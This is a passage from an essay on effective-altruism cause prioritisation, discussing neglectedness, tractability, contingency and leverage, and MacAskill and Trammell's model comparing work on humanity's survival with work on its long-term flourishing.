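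This depends on diminishing returns. If volunteers are copying out 1,000 parish registers at one a day, they achieve as much on the nine-hundredth day as on the first. By then, neglectedness in Cotton-Barratt's sense has fallen by a factor of 900, so tractability in his sense has to rise by the same factor to keep the product constant, which MacAskill and colleagues find counterintuitive. They suggest comparing the progress that the next unit of work would make with the average progress per unit over the whole problem, a ratio they call leverage. Leverage is always 1 for the registers, but when returns diminish, it falls as people solve the easy parts.

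### Contingency and neglectedness

Contingency and neglectedness are different, although both reduce the credit someone gets when other people are involved. Contingency depends on what would have happened without an event, while neglectedness depends on how much work people are already putting into a problem. Many people worked on the US Constitution, so another delegate might have added little, yet its final form was highly contingent. A problem that almost nobody works on is neglected, but if a future government is certain to solve it anyway, solving it now has low contingency.

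The two can move together, as they do in a model of research that Cotton-Barratt published in December 2014. He assumed that extra work usually brings forward a solution that would have come later anyway, much as Beckstead assumed about the light bulb. If others spend R dollars a year on a problem, one more dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years. He supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on nuclear fusion, so one more dollar would bring fusion forward by about six thousandths of a second. He also supposed that fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, with an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level, and he estimated a return of about $22 for every dollar.

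In this model, the more others spend, the less each dollar adds to the time people have fusion. But this link depends on assuming that someone will eventually solve the problem. If nobody else ever would, the person who solved it would deserve credit for all the years afterwards, even in a crowded field.

### Beckstead's informal version

Beckstead had weighed considerations like neglectedness and tractability in 2013, though MacAskill and colleagues do not cite him. He favoured work on existential risk partly because there are no great "market, governmental, and philanthropic incentives" to address the threats, which is a point about neglectedness. His suggestion that smaller trajectory changes might be easier to bring about concerns tractability. He never put these points into a formula or attached numbers to them.

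The dates give no reason to think that Beckstead borrowed these criteria from Karnofsky's list, or Karnofsky from him. The EA Forum wiki dates Karnofsky's development of the framework to around 2013 and cites his posts from 15 and 30 May of that year. Beckstead finished his dissertation that month, and his post on astronomical waste, which mentions both tractability and existing effort, is from 27 May. In a comment on Karnofsky's 2014 post, Beckstead asked which policy areas GiveWell had considered but did not discuss the criteria.

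Toby Ord, who has also put the value of the long-term future into formal terms, thanks Beckstead in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* for early discussions about "quantifying the value of advancements", meaning changes that bring the whole trajectory forward in time, and thanks MacAskill and Cotton-Barratt for later conversations.

### Survival and flourishing

In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (August 2025), MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell apply the ITN test directly to the choice between preventing catastrophe and improving the future. They approximate the expected value of the future as S × F. S, for surviving, is the probability that no event this century leaves the future with almost no value. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if civilisation survives, as a share of the best feasible value. An improvement that adds no time raises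 F, so the model still works when duration is zero.

They suppose that S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, which makes the future worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.1 percentage points to that value, and raising F by one percentage point adds 0.8, eight times as much. They prefer to compare proportional reductions in each problem, in line with Cotton-Barratt's definition of scale. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1 per cent raises S from 80 to 80.2 per cent, while cutting the shortfall in flourishing by 1 per cent raises F from 10 to 10.9 per cent and adds 36 times as much value. Their own estimates of S and F give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, and they settle on about 100.

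Multiplying averages in the model can also be misleading. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. On average, F is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent. But anyone who prevents a catastrophe has probably done so in the badly run world, where catastrophes are more likely. The future they have saved has an expected F of only 1.9 per cent, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what one would calculate from the averages.

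MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. Most people don't want to die, and the US government's value of about $10 million per life implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Few people care in the same way about how later generations use resources outside the solar system. This also makes flourishing harder to work on, because campaigners would have to persuade people to care about something new. Work on flourishing may also need international agreement, for example on rules for settling space, whereas a single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic.

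MacAskill and Trammell therefore put the tractability of flourishing 10 to 100 times lower, which roughly cancels its greater neglectedness. This leaves flourishing with a hundredfold advantage in scale, but they say only that it is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as survival. That caution seems right, since they call tractability their least certain estimate and say that if the case for flourishing fails, tractability is probably the reason.

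Beckstead had suggested that smaller improvements might be easier than preventing a catastrophe, but MacAskill and Trammell think this work is currently harder. Both can be true, because a very small improvement may be easy even if it is hard to close a hundredth of the gap between the expected future and the best one. MacAskill and Trammell also expect tractability to improve. When there were almost no organisations to work for or donate to on the risk of an AI takeover, they were very sceptical that anyone could make progress on it. They now think that years of basic research and institution-building proved them wrong.
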